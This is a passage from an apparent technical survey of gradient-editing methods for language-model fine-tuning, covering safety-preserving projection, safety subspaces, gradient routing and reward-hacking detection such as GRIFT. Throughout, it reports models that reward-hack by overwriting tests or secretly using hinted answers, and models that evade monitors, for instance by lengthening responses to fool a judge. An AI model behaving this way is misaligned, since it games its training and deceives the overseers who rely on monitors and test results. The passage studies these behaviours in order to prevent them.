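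OGPSA projects even when the gradients don't conflict, unlike SafeGrad and SPF. Sun and colleagues prove that the projected direction reduces the safety loss faster than any other direction that leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order. They state that this is a local result about the chosen reference losses and doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 safety examples in two stages, first with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely than the other. The table shows some of the percentage scores, where higher is better. "Standard" means both stages without projection.

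| Benchmark | Qwen, original | Standard | OGPSA | Llama, original | Standard | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

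On Qwen, OGPSA almost fully restored the ability to follow instructions with little loss of safety, though general knowledge fell further than with standard training. On Llama, it recovered more than half of the lost instruction-following ability but lost a substantial part of the safety gain on WildChat.

Sun and colleagues summarise ten benchmarks with an average gain, which OGPSA raises from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. These figures match the average relative change from the original model's scores, which gives heavy weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. On Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for about 86% of the improvement, although its score rose by only 2.5 points. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than all of the improvement, and the average gain on the other nine benchmarks is slightly lower with OGPSA. The individual scores are better evidence, and Sun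 and colleagues also recommend looking at them.

The reference gradients become outdated as the model changes, as in the curvature example, so OGPSA recomputes them every 5 steps during DPO and every 30 during supervised fine-tuning. In DPO on Qwen, recomputing them every 5 steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.4%. Never recomputing them gave 1.5%, about the same as without projection. Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour and 49 minutes without OGPSA, 2 hours and 56 minutes with it, and 4 hours and 5 minutes when the researchers mixed in 10,000 general examples instead.

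### Keeping only trusted directions

The methods above remove a few protected directions and allow all others. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead allow a few trusted directions and remove the rest. This could be useful against reward hacking because the developer needs examples of honest solutions but no monitor that recognises hacks.

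Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment, starts with a short period of supervised training on clean data. Singular value decomposition then breaks down the change in each weight matrix into patterns, as in SPF. The method keeps the output directions $u_1,\dots,u_K$ of the $K$ strongest patterns and their strengths $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_K$. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each matrix's gradient $G$ with

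$$G'=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_K}\,u_i u_i^{\top}G$$

The constraint applies only to the output side of each matrix. An update can change how strongly any input affects the layer's output along the trusted directions, but it can't add a new output direction. With $K=1$, everything that reinforcement learning adds to a matrix moves the layer's output along a single line.

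Deng and colleagues chose this constraint after comparing a clean training run with one in which the model learned to hack. They measured how similar the main output direction of the accumulated update was at steps 20 and 80, and found a similarity of around 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.2 lower in the hacking run. The change of direction occurred together with the hacking, but this comparison doesn't show that it caused the hacking.

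They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B with mathematics problems that contained a loophole. The true reward below comes from a version without the loophole.

| Method | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Best other baseline | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.000 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
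| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. With 5 or 10 trusted directions, it showed no hacking until around step 200, and with one direction it didn't reach the same level of hacking within 400 steps. Deng and colleagues describe this as a delay and call their work a preliminary study.

The clean directions may matter less than the results suggest. Projecting onto a few directions discards most of the gradient, and the weights in the formula shrink what remains. If ten directions were equally strong, the method would multiply each component by 0.1. Smaller updates alone could delay hacking, although an optimizer such as Adam would undo some of the shrinking. The baselines include two methods that smooth training, but no run with a lower learning rate or with randomly chosen directions. The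 random-direction run would be the more informative control because it would still restrict the updates and would remove only the information from the clean data.

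## Whether safety occupies its own directions in weight space

Projection can protect refusals with little loss on the new task only if a few directions of change account for most of the damage and the new task doesn't need them. Some methods calculate these directions once, from a finished model, and assume they form a safety subspace, a fixed set of directions (with all their combinations) that matters for safety and little else. If such a subspace exists, a provider can remove it from any customer's update and lose almost nothing. Otherwise, removing the directions also discards some of what the customer wanted the model to learn, and harmful changes can still get through along other directions.

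### The shape of safety gradients

Zhang and colleagues make the case for a compact subspace. Their method, SPF, removes about ten output directions per weight matrix. They used the same singular value decomposition as SPF to calculate the strongest patterns' share of the squared length of each matrix's gradient.

| Gradient | Patterns counted | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
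| Safety | 10 | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| Mathematics | 10 | 45% | 48% | 32% |
| SQL | 10 | 35% | 32% | 40% |
| Safety | 100 | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Mathematics | 100 | 77% | 80% | 75% |
| SQL | 100 | 70% | 74% | 82% |

Safety gradients are clearly more compact, but this may be because refusals are repetitive and have little to do with safety. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per token, and tokens that need similar corrections contribute similar matrices. Refusals repeat much the same few words, far more than solutions to mathematics problems do. Measuring the gradient on equally repetitive harmless replies, such as thank-you messages, would help show whether safety or repetition explains the compactness.

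Zhang and colleagues also tracked the cosine similarity between the safety gradient and the task gradient while fine-tuning Llama. It was strongly negative for harmful examples. For mathematics and SQL, it fluctuated around zero and was negative more often than positive. They present this as a conflict between two subspaces, but it also means the subspaces are not fully separate. If the task gradients had no component in the safety subspace, the cosine would always be zero and projection would have nothing to remove.

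Their last measurement supports using a single safety example. They compared the output directions $U_1$ of one example's gradient with the output directions $U_B$ of a whole batch's gradient:

$$\phi=\frac{\|U_1^{\top}U_B\|_F^2}{\min(r_1,r_B)}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_B$ are the numbers of directions in the two sets, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The score is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if the larger set contains the smaller. On Llama it was above 0.8. Two random sets of ten directions in a layer with 4,096 outputs would score about 0.002, so the agreement is far above chance if the sets are that small. But the comparison doesn't include the gradient of one mathematics example. If that gradient also overlapped heavily with the safety batch's, the shared directions would be ones that the model uses for learning in general.

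### Tests on finished updates

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) made comparisons of this kind using finished weight updates instead of gradients. They studied two Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the base version's weights from those of the developer's aligned version, which had learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They took the strongest output directions of this alignment update as their candidate for a safety subspace.

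They then fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. From each finished update they kept only the part inside the candidate subspace. A subspace specific to safety should contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematics update. The candidate subspace contained about the same share of both, and no more than random subspaces of the same size did.

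The alignment directions nevertheless affected behaviour more than random ones did. The table shows how much of the full change remained when the researchers kept half of all directions. The percentages are calculated from the published scores for mathematics accuracy and harmfulness. The random columns average two kinds of random subspace.

| Model | Mathematics gain, alignment directions | Mathematics gain, random | Rise in harm, alignment directions | Rise in harm, random |
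|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 7% | 44% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 41% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 23% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour alike, because any update along them has a large effect. The scores support the claim that both increase, but it is less clear whether they increase equally. In three of the five models, the alignment directions added at least twice as much to the harm as to the mathematics gain. Noise could account for much of this gap, because the underlying differences in mathematics accuracy are only one to three percentage points. Still, the results do not rule out directions that are partly specific to safety.

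A second experiment mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the alignment directions from the resulting update. Ponkshe and colleagues report that harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing the alignment directions lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, for about the same reduction in harmfulness. The published scores are hard to interpret because their caption describes keeping the directions rather than removing them, and the scores rise with the number of directions, as they would if the researchers had kept them.

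The researchers also looked for a safety subspace outside the alignment directions. Alignment training strengthens refusals and harmful fine-tuning weakens them, so if safety has its own directions, the two updates should share them. The researchers compared the alignment, harmful and mathematics updates in pairs, using Zhang and colleagues' overlap formula, which ignores whether an update moves forwards or backwards along a direction. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, but in no layer of any model did the alignment and harmful updates overlap the most.

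Part of this may be because the mathematics and harmful updates both start from the aligned model and use the same training settings, while the alignment update comes from the developer's own, very different training. That explanation doesn't fit a further test in which the researchers themselves trained base models on safe answers. The safety update there overlapped most with the mathematics update, even though the safe and harmful answers came from the same dataset. However, this safety training was weak, so the update may have captured little safe behavior. It lowered Llama 2's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, whereas the developer's version scored 1.74.

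### How both findings can be true

Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient at one set of parameter values, while Ponkshe and colleagues measured the sum of all the steps in a training run. A gradient can be confined to a few directions at every step while those directions keep changing. For example, the gradient of the loss $(x^2+y^2)/2$ points along $x$ at $(1,0)$ but along $y$ at $(0,1)$.

A large overlap between two updates also doesn't mean that one undoes the other. The overlap formula compares only the output side of each matrix. Suppose the task and safety gradients of a small layer are

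$$G_{\text{task}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_{\text{safety}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the task gradient and the safety gradient both change a layer's first output, so the overlap between their output directions is 1. The task gradient changes how that output responds to the first input, while the safety gradient changes how it responds to the second. Multiplying the two gradient matrices entry by entry and adding the results gives zero, so a small step on the task leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. Shared output directions therefore don't prove that learning mathematics must damage refusals.

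They also don't prove that protecting refusals must greatly slow learning on the task. Projecting away the component along a single safety gradient reduces first-order progress on the task by a fraction equal to the square of the cosine between the two gradients. Yi and colleagues reported a cosine of −0.16 for entirely harmful data, which gives a reduction of about 2.6%. SPF reduces progress more because it removes whole output directions.

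The timing of the projection matters too. Ponkshe and colleagues projected each update once, after training had finished, so no later training could make up for what the projection removed. SPF projects during training, and later steps can still reduce the task loss through other weight changes. This could explain why mathematics accuracy fell in the first study and hardly changed in the second. Projecting the same model's updates both ways would test this explanation.

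So the findings are compatible. Ponkshe and colleagues distinguish between a direction that strongly affects refusals in one version of a model and a stable subspace that encodes only safety and survives further training. Their evidence counts against the existence of the stable subspace. They also predict that projection-based defences are unlikely to suppress harm without a comparable loss of usefulness. Their experiments can't support a claim that broad, because none of the experiments recalculated the directions during training.

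### Methods that need a lasting subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues say that Safe LoRA and SaLoRA rely on the stronger assumption. Safe LoRA projects a fine-tuning update onto the alignment directions if the two are too dissimilar, and SaLoRA restricts training to directions at right angles to the model's existing safety features. The results for Llama 2 are a particular problem for Safe LoRA's approach. Keeping only the alignment part of the harmful update preserved 52% of the rise in harm, compared with 23% for a random part of the same size. Projection may therefore reduce harm mainly by making the update smaller.

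SPF and SafeGrad depend much less on safety having its own directions, because they recalculate the safety gradient at every step. That gradient gives the direction in which the chosen safety loss changes fastest at that step, whether or not other abilities depend on the same weights. These methods still need a safety loss that reflects refusal behavior in general, and a task that the model can learn through updates in other directions.

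Zhang and colleagues' proof that SPF barely slows learning assumes that the removed directions are random and independent of the task gradient. Under that assumption, if each matrix has $r$ output directions and SPF removes $k$ of them, the bound on convergence worsens by a factor of $r/(r-k)$, or about 1.002 for 10 directions out of 4,096. But the assumption doesn't fit the measurements, because SPF acts only when the two gradients conflict, so the removed directions are not independent of the task gradient. The small measured loss in task performance is better evidence than the proof that SPF barely slows learning.

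OGPSA, which protects general ability during safety training, also relies on regularly recalculated gradients. Trusted-direction alignment instead keeps the directions from a short clean training run throughout reinforcement learning. It requires the directions of honest learning to remain useful, but not a safety subspace.

### Important components change during training

Methods that find the important parts of a network and then update only those parts face a similar problem. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits, the components and connections that matter most for a task, through fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They found each circuit by replacing signals on individual connections and measuring the effect on the output. They repeated this during training to measure how much each connection's importance had changed.

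Circuits changed even for tasks that the model already did well. Attention components changed more than MLPs, and the attention changes were largest for tasks such as continuing a repeated pattern. Circuits for recalling facts changed less.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a circuit identified before training is a useful guide to which components to update. They fine-tuned Mistral on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on a set of science questions. They updated either all components, the 800 that looked most important before training, or 800 random ones with the same balance of attention and MLPs. Updating only 800 components worked better than updating all of them, but the selected components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Selecting a larger circuit did give an advantage.

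The researchers then took the components that had become important by the end of an ordinary training run and updated these from the start of a new run, which worked clearly better. The choice of components therefore matters, but a developer would have to complete one training run to learn which ones to update in the next.

They suspect that earlier successes came from tasks whose circuits hardly move. An unlearning experiment weakly supports this idea. On the biology section of WMDP, updating the selected components made the model fail on 73.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for random components. For continuing repeated patterns, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%.

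None of these tasks involves refusing harmful requests, and the components are whole weight matrices, not directions within them. The study is therefore a reason to check whether safety directions also go out of date, but it doesn't measure how quickly they do. Ponkshe and colleagues cite earlier studies that address the question more directly, with mixed results. Two found that freezing the parameters most important for safety didn't keep a model safe during fine-tuning, while another reported success by freezing certain layers.

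### Safety in activations

A direction in weight space is a way to change a model's parameters, while a direction in activation space is a pattern in the numbers a layer produces for a particular input. Evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other, since a large change to the weights can leave the activations for a given prompt almost unchanged.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful or toxic text. The main directions of variation for the two harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable, but overlap doesn't test separability. If harmful prompts lie at height 1 and harmless prompts at height −1, and both groups spread widely from left to right, they share a main direction of variation,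 but a horizontal line still separates them perfectly. The researchers accept an earlier finding that removing one direction from a model's activations stopped it from refusing.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied activations in three guard models, which screen messages for other AI systems. They first used a small set of harmful and harmless prompts to choose 32 activation directions in each layer as a safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and measured how far activations had moved inside that subspace and how well harmful and harmless prompts remained separated. They also compared the overall arrangement of the prompts with the original using CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when the arrangement is unchanged.

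| Final layer | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals before fine-tuning | 85% | 5% | 35% |
| Refusals after fine-tuning | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Movement inside the subspace, relative to total movement | 77% | 51% | 65% |
| Separation score before | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Separation score after | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1.01 |
| CKA after | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Hossain and colleagues argue that guard models are easy to damage because they concentrate safety in a few directions. The movement in LlamaGuard and WildGuard was indeed concentrated, since a random change in a layer with 4,096 outputs would have only about 9% of its length inside 32 directions. But the subspace was not very specific to safety. One direction is roughly the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activation, and the others mostly describe how prompts vary within each group,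 which could reflect topic or wording. A subspace built the same way from two harmless topics might show just as much movement.

The collapse of Granite Guardian also needs checking. Its separation score, the distance between the two groups and its CKA all fell to exactly zero, so its final activations apparently no longer depended on the input. This is surprising after fewer than 200 steps of adapter training, and a numerical fault could produce the same values.

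The refusal rates add little support, because they come from responses to 20 prompts, sorted by keyword. LlamaGuard is designed to classify messages, and 90% of its responses were ambiguous by this measure before fine-tuning. Afterward, its refusals rose while its separation score fell. WildGuard ended with the same CKA as LlamaGuard, but its refusals fell by 30 percentage points. Because the three models behave so differently, it seems premature to claim that this geometry reliably predicts safety.

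The behavioural evidence is better for WildGuard. On four sets of harmful prompts, its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. When Hossain and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for movement inside the fixed subspace, the rate fell to 3.6%, below the original. The penalty barely changed the movement, which averaged 17.17 in the final layer with the penalty and 17.21 without it. But it did increase the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, so the model became safer even though it still moved along the directions the method was meant to protect.

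## What changes to data or reward can and cannot reproduce

Editing gradients takes more engineering than dropping an example or changing its score, so it is worth doing only if the simpler changes can't produce the same result. Some of the methods described so far are exactly equivalent to a change in the data or the loss. Gradient routing generally has no such equivalent during training, although another procedure can sometimes produce the same final model.

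### Interventions on a whole example

Masking every parameter for an example has the same effect as filtering it out. In supervised training, the only difference is the size of the step. If one of 100 examples has a mask of zero and the average still counts all 100, the gradient is 1% smaller than if the average counted only the other 99.

Timing also matters in reinforcement learning, because GRPO compares each reply with the rest of its group. In the banana example, the monitor flags both replies containing "actually". The two unflagged replies then have the following advantages.

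| Reply | Flagged replies dropped before computing advantages | Flagged replies masked afterwards | GRAFT's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | −1.00 | 0.42 | −0.12 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.12 |

Dropping the flagged replies before computing advantages makes the honest reply less likely, while masking them afterwards makes both unflagged replies more likely. No choice of rewards would give the unflagged replies advantages of 0.42 and 0.65 and the flagged ones zero, because GRPO's advantages always add up to zero within a group. To get those values, a developer would have to weight the replies in the loss.

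Multiplying an example's whole gradient by 3 is the same as giving its loss a weight of 3. In reinforcement learning, it is the same as tripling the response's advantage. A reward penalty is less precise because it changes the average and spread of the group's rewards, which also changes the advantages of the unflagged responses.

### Projection as a weight on the safety loss

Projecting the task gradient $g$ only when it conflicts with the safety gradient $s$ is the same as adding some of the safety gradient to it:

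$$g'=g+\lambda s,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;-\frac{g\cdot s}{|s|^2}\right)$$

This is one step on the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the safety loss, with $\lambda$ recomputed at every step. In the earlier example, with $g=(2,-3)$ and $s=(1,1)$, $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the next task gradient is $(2,-5)$, $\lambda$ rises to 1.5, and if it is $(3,2)$, $\lambda$ is zero. A method that projects even when the gradients agree would set $\lambda$ to −2.5 for $(3,2)$, subtracting 2.5 times the safety loss.

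The same formula appears in constrained optimisation. *Text2Data* (2024), which fine-tunes a generative model while protecting what it learned earlier, uses the weight

$$\lambda=\max\left(\frac{\varphi-g\cdot s}{|s|^2},\;0\right)$$

where $\varphi$ sets how much the step must reduce the protected loss. Setting $\varphi$ to zero gives projection on conflict. Setting it to $|s|^2$ in the first example gives a weight of 1.5 and an update direction of $(3.5,-1.5)$, so a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the safety loss by about 0.2. SafeGrad, which projects and then adds the safety gradient, takes exactly this step. The two methods differ when the gradients agree strongly. For $g=(3,2)$, the constraint already holds and the formula adds nothing, while SafeGrad still adds the whole safety gradient.

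This equivalence suggests that a fixed weight on the safety loss, tuned for each task, would be a fairer control for projection experiments. If projection does better than this control, the benefit comes from adjusting the weight automatically. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad is similarly equivalent to rescaling the task losses at every step.

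It also shows that PCGrad, when used with two tasks, stops wherever their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Suppose the task gradient is $g=(-2,-2)$ and the safety gradient is $s=(1,1)$. Projection leaves nothing of the task gradient, so training on the task stops. The plain sum of the two losses still has a gradient of $(-1,-1)$, so training on it would keep improving the task while making safety somewhat worse. A fixed weight of 2 on the safety loss would stop training at the same point as projection, but the developer doesn't know this weight in advance.

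The weight $\lambda$ can become very large when the safety gradient $s$ is small, a problem that *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (2025) analyses. If $s$ shrinks to $(0.01,0.01)$ in the first example, $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 to 50. The correction $\lambda s$ remains $(0.5,0.5)$, so the step doesn't grow, but a tiny safety gradient, which may be mostly noise, changes the update as much as a large one. *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2026) adds a constant to the denominator of $\lambda$. With a constant of 0.01, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.98 and the correction nearly disappears.

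Some forms of projection have no such equivalent. SPF removes whole output directions from each weight matrix. Suppose the task and safety gradients of a layer are

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_s=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding $G_s$ with a weight of 1 removes the conflict and keeps the entry of 1 in the task gradient. SPF removes the entire first row, which leaves nothing, and no weight on the safety loss would produce that result. Projecting Adam's final update also differs from weighting the loss, because Adam would rescale the added safety gradient along with the rest of the gradient.

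### Parameters that follow different losses

Gradient routing lets different parts of the network be trained on different losses. In the earlier two-parameter model, which predicts $a+b$, SGTM trains $a$ on ordinary data with $b$ switched off and trains $b$ on flagged data with both switched on. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the update to $a$ is $-(a-1)$ and the update to $b$ is $-(a+b-3)$.

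A symmetry test can show whether one loss could produce both updates. For any smooth loss, the slope along $a$ changes with $b$ at the same rate as the slope along $b$ changes with $a$. Here the two rates are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\big[-(a-1)\big]=0,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial a}\big[-(a+b-3)\big]=-1$$

They differ, so no single loss has these updates as its downhill direction.

Assuming that such a loss exists leads to a contradiction. Suppose we follow the sides of a square from $(0,0)$ through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, adding up the changes in loss that the updates imply. The four sides contribute −0.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5, which sum to 1, so the loss at $(0,0)$ would have to differ from itself by 1.

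Failing the test is common and not necessarily a problem. Giving two parameters different learning rates can also make an update fail, although here no fixed learning rates would restore the symmetry, because the zero cross-derivative would stay zero. Projection can fail too, even though each of its steps matches a step on some weighted loss. For example, if the task gradient is always $(1,0)$ and the safety loss is $(x^2+y^2)/2$, the cross-derivatives of the projected gradient at $(-1,1)$ are unequal (0.5 and 0).

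Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, applied the test to a common shortcut in reinforcement learning, which omits one of the factors that discount later rewards. They proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In one problem they constructed, it drives the policy towards a total reward of −99 when the opposite policy would earn 99. But they also note that temporal-difference learning, a standard method for predicting future rewards, converges under suitable conditions even though its update generally isn't a gradient. So the test can't show whether routing will work well.

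The test also doesn't rule out reaching the same endpoint another way. The routed updates settle at $a=1$ and $b=2$, which is also the minimum of

$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(a+b-3)^2$$

A developer could train both parameters on this loss without gradient masks, as long as ordinary data still ran with $b$ switched off. The developer could also train $a$ on ordinary data, freeze it, and then train $b$ on flagged data. The adapters in the GRAM comparison worked this way, and with complete labels they did about as well as routing.

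The path still matters if training stops early. Starting from zero with small steps, $a$ rises steadily to 1 with routing. If both parameters instead follow the combined loss, $a$ rises to about 1.32 before returning to 1, because the flagged data also increase it. Deleting $b$ at that peak would leave some of the unwanted behaviour in $a$.

It matters even more when many parameter settings fit the data equally well, as in a large network. In the earlier absorption example, where every forget example had a target of 1 and 80% had labels, routing ended with a retain parameter of 1/6 and a forget parameter of 5/6. Ordinary training from the same starting point would end with both at 1/2. Both models predict 1, so any loss or reward that depends only on the full model's predictions is the same for both. After the forget parameter is ablated, the routed model predicts 0.17 and the ordinary one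 predicts 0.5. To favour the routed model by changing the loss, a developer would have to measure what the model does with the forget parameter switched off.

### When no reward describes the wanted behaviour

In the gridworld experiment, the agent should go to the Diamond. The agent can see which targets are under oversight, and the developer can identify only those targets. Cloud and colleagues state that no reward function can specify the intended behaviour in this setting.

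The claim is correct for rewards based on the developer's labels. If neither target is under oversight, reaching either one produces the same label, "reached something", and therefore the same reward, so an agent that maximises reward has no reason to prefer the Diamond. With 1% oversight, this happens in about 98% of grids. The obstacle is missing information, since a reward function with access to the true target would solve the problem.

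At higher levels of oversight, the experiment could have used a better reward. The penalised agent earned 1 for reaching either a Diamond under oversight or any target without oversight. If a target without oversight earned 0.5 instead, the agent would prefer a Diamond under oversight to a Ghost without it, even with the experiment's discount of 3% per step. With 30% oversight, only the Diamond is under oversight in 21% of grids, so this change might have noticeably improved the baseline. It wouldn't help in the 49% of grids where neither target is under oversight.

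A comparison in the paper's appendix shows that the difficulty arises because the labels are connected to what the agent observes. In the comparison, called oracle filtering, the developer knows the true outcome for a random sample of episodes, and nothing the agent observes indicates which episodes are in the sample. Training on these episodes alone, with an ordinary reward, produced an agent that went to the Diamond in all cases. With 10% of episodes labelled, oracle filtering needed three to four times as many training steps as routing to reach the same performance, but it eventually did better. Ordinary data filtering would therefore work if the developer removed whatever distinguishes labelled episodes from the agent's observations, though the developer may not know what that is.

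An agent can still learn a behaviour that no reward specifies. In the repeated gridworld experiment, stopping the penalised agent's training early worked nearly as well as routing with 1% oversight. The routed agent needed its trained gate as well as the gradient masks. Without routing, the experts didn't specialise reliably, and without a trained gate, their specialisation faded during training.

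### A monitor outside the reward

Ward and colleagues argue that GRAFT doesn't teach a model to evade the monitor, because the monitor never changes the reward in the main task. This holds for the model with both adapters on, which gets the same reward for a visible hack as for a hidden one. GRAFT's baseline even gives visible hacks a slightly larger advantage. The earlier group contained a correct answer, a wrong answer and two flagged hacks, each with an advantage of 1.15. If one hack had escaped the monitor, its advantage would have been 0.77, because its high reward would have raised the baseline.

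The argument is weaker for the deployed model, because the retain adapter trains on the same unflagged responses that a filter would have kept. Whether it learns hidden hacks from them depends on what the forget adapter has learned. In the addition task with the flagged and unflagged forms swapped, what the forget adapter had learned was not enough to prevent this.

Selection can also return after training. Suppose a developer trains 20 models with different settings and keeps the one with the fewest flagged responses. The developer would choose a model with no visible hacks and 20% hidden ones over a model with 3% visible hacks. Choosing one of 20 runs conveys at most about 4.3 bits of information, far less than a reward applied to thousands of responses, but the selection pressure builds up if the developer repeats this for each new version.

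Ward and colleagues chose the settings of their penalty baseline partly by the lowest rate of detectable hacks. This probably didn't cause the hidden hacking they found, since other penalty sizes gave similar results. But it shows how easily a monitor can become part of how settings are chosen, because the true hacking rate isn't available in practice. It would help to reserve a second monitor, with different blind spots, for comparing finished models.

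### Penalties and screening compared

The LeetCode experiments, in which Qwen3-4B could overwrite the test function, also compared penalties with screening. Screening is a form of data filtering because it excludes flagged responses from the update. The researchers ran each combination three times.

With perfect labels, the hacking rate was 0.9% under screening, slightly higher than under penalties. Screening never pushes the model away from a hack. The related habit of writing a new test function alongside a correct answer also kept growing under screening.

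The gap between penalizing and screening was larger with imperfect monitors. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught around 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalizing the solutions it flagged still gave good protection, while screening them out failed in two of three runs. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. At equal monitor accuracy, however, screening preserved coding performance better by 2.3 percentage points, because it ignores wrongly flagged honest solutions instead of punishing them.

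The failed penalty run shows why the size of a penalty matters. A passing solution earned 3 points, the correct format earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. The monitor caught 90% of hacks, so the average hack earned

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$$

An ordinary wrong answer earned only 0.5, so hacking was still better than failing. To remove that advantage, the penalty must exceed the gain from hacking divided by the share of hacks caught, which is 3/0.9, or about 3.33 points. If the monitor caught half the hacks, the penalty would have to exceed 6 points. If the monitor never catches a particular kind of hack, as in Countdown-Code, no penalty can remove the advantage.

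The researchers also saw signs of evasion. In runs where the model learned to hack, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. In one run, responses became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. That run probably used screening, since the judge worked well as a penalty. If so, a monitor can encourage evasion without being part of the reward, because only the hacks that the screen misses influence training. There were too few runs to be sure, and the benchmark didn't include gradient routing.

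### Reading gradients to select data

A developer can also use gradients to choose data, without changing the update. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRIFT, a method for reward hacks that are hard to recognise in the text. In one task, a mathematics prompt contains the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and the model uses it while writing a plausible derivation.

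For each response, GRIFT computes the gradient that would make the response more likely. To save computation, it does this only for small adapters in the five layers where the model's representations change most. It then compresses each gradient with a random projection and sorts the results into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, inspects the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks.

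GRIFT detected hacks better than a language model reading the reasoning, and better than TRACE, which tests how early in its reasoning a model can give the right answer. In the logic and coding tasks, GRIFT's F1 score was about 80% and TRACE's was about 60%. F1 combines the share of hacks found with the share of flags that are right. GRIFT had the benefit of 32 inspected responses, while the other two methods used no labels.

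To reduce hacking, Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacks became dominant and sampled responses with correct final answers. They removed the responses that looked like hacks and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the rest. They counted a solution as genuine only if it stayed correct when the hint in the prompt was wrong.

| Training | Mathematics, genuine solutions | Code, genuine solutions |
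|---|---|---|
| Prompts without loopholes | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| No intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on random correct responses | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on responses chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuned on responses chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

In mathematics, most of the improvement over no intervention comes from stopping early, and GRIFT adds another 6.6 percentage points. The gap between accuracy with the correct hint and the rate of genuine solutions roughly measures the remaining hacks. GRIFT reduced this gap from 11.5 to 8.6 points in mathematics and from 29.9 to 9.5 points in coding.

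The method has to start early, because once hacks make up more than 90% of the responses, the clustering tends to divide the responses into two groups of more similar size, and detection gets worse. A developer must therefore notice that hacking has begun before knowing which responses are hacks. GRIFT also has the same main limitation as filtering, because any hack in the selected data still trains the whole model. Its labels could instead set the masks for gradient routing, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

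### The methods side by side

The table compares the main options. For projection and routing, the costs are measurements from individual experiments and would differ in other settings.

| Method | Labels needed | Extra compute | What remains in the model | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
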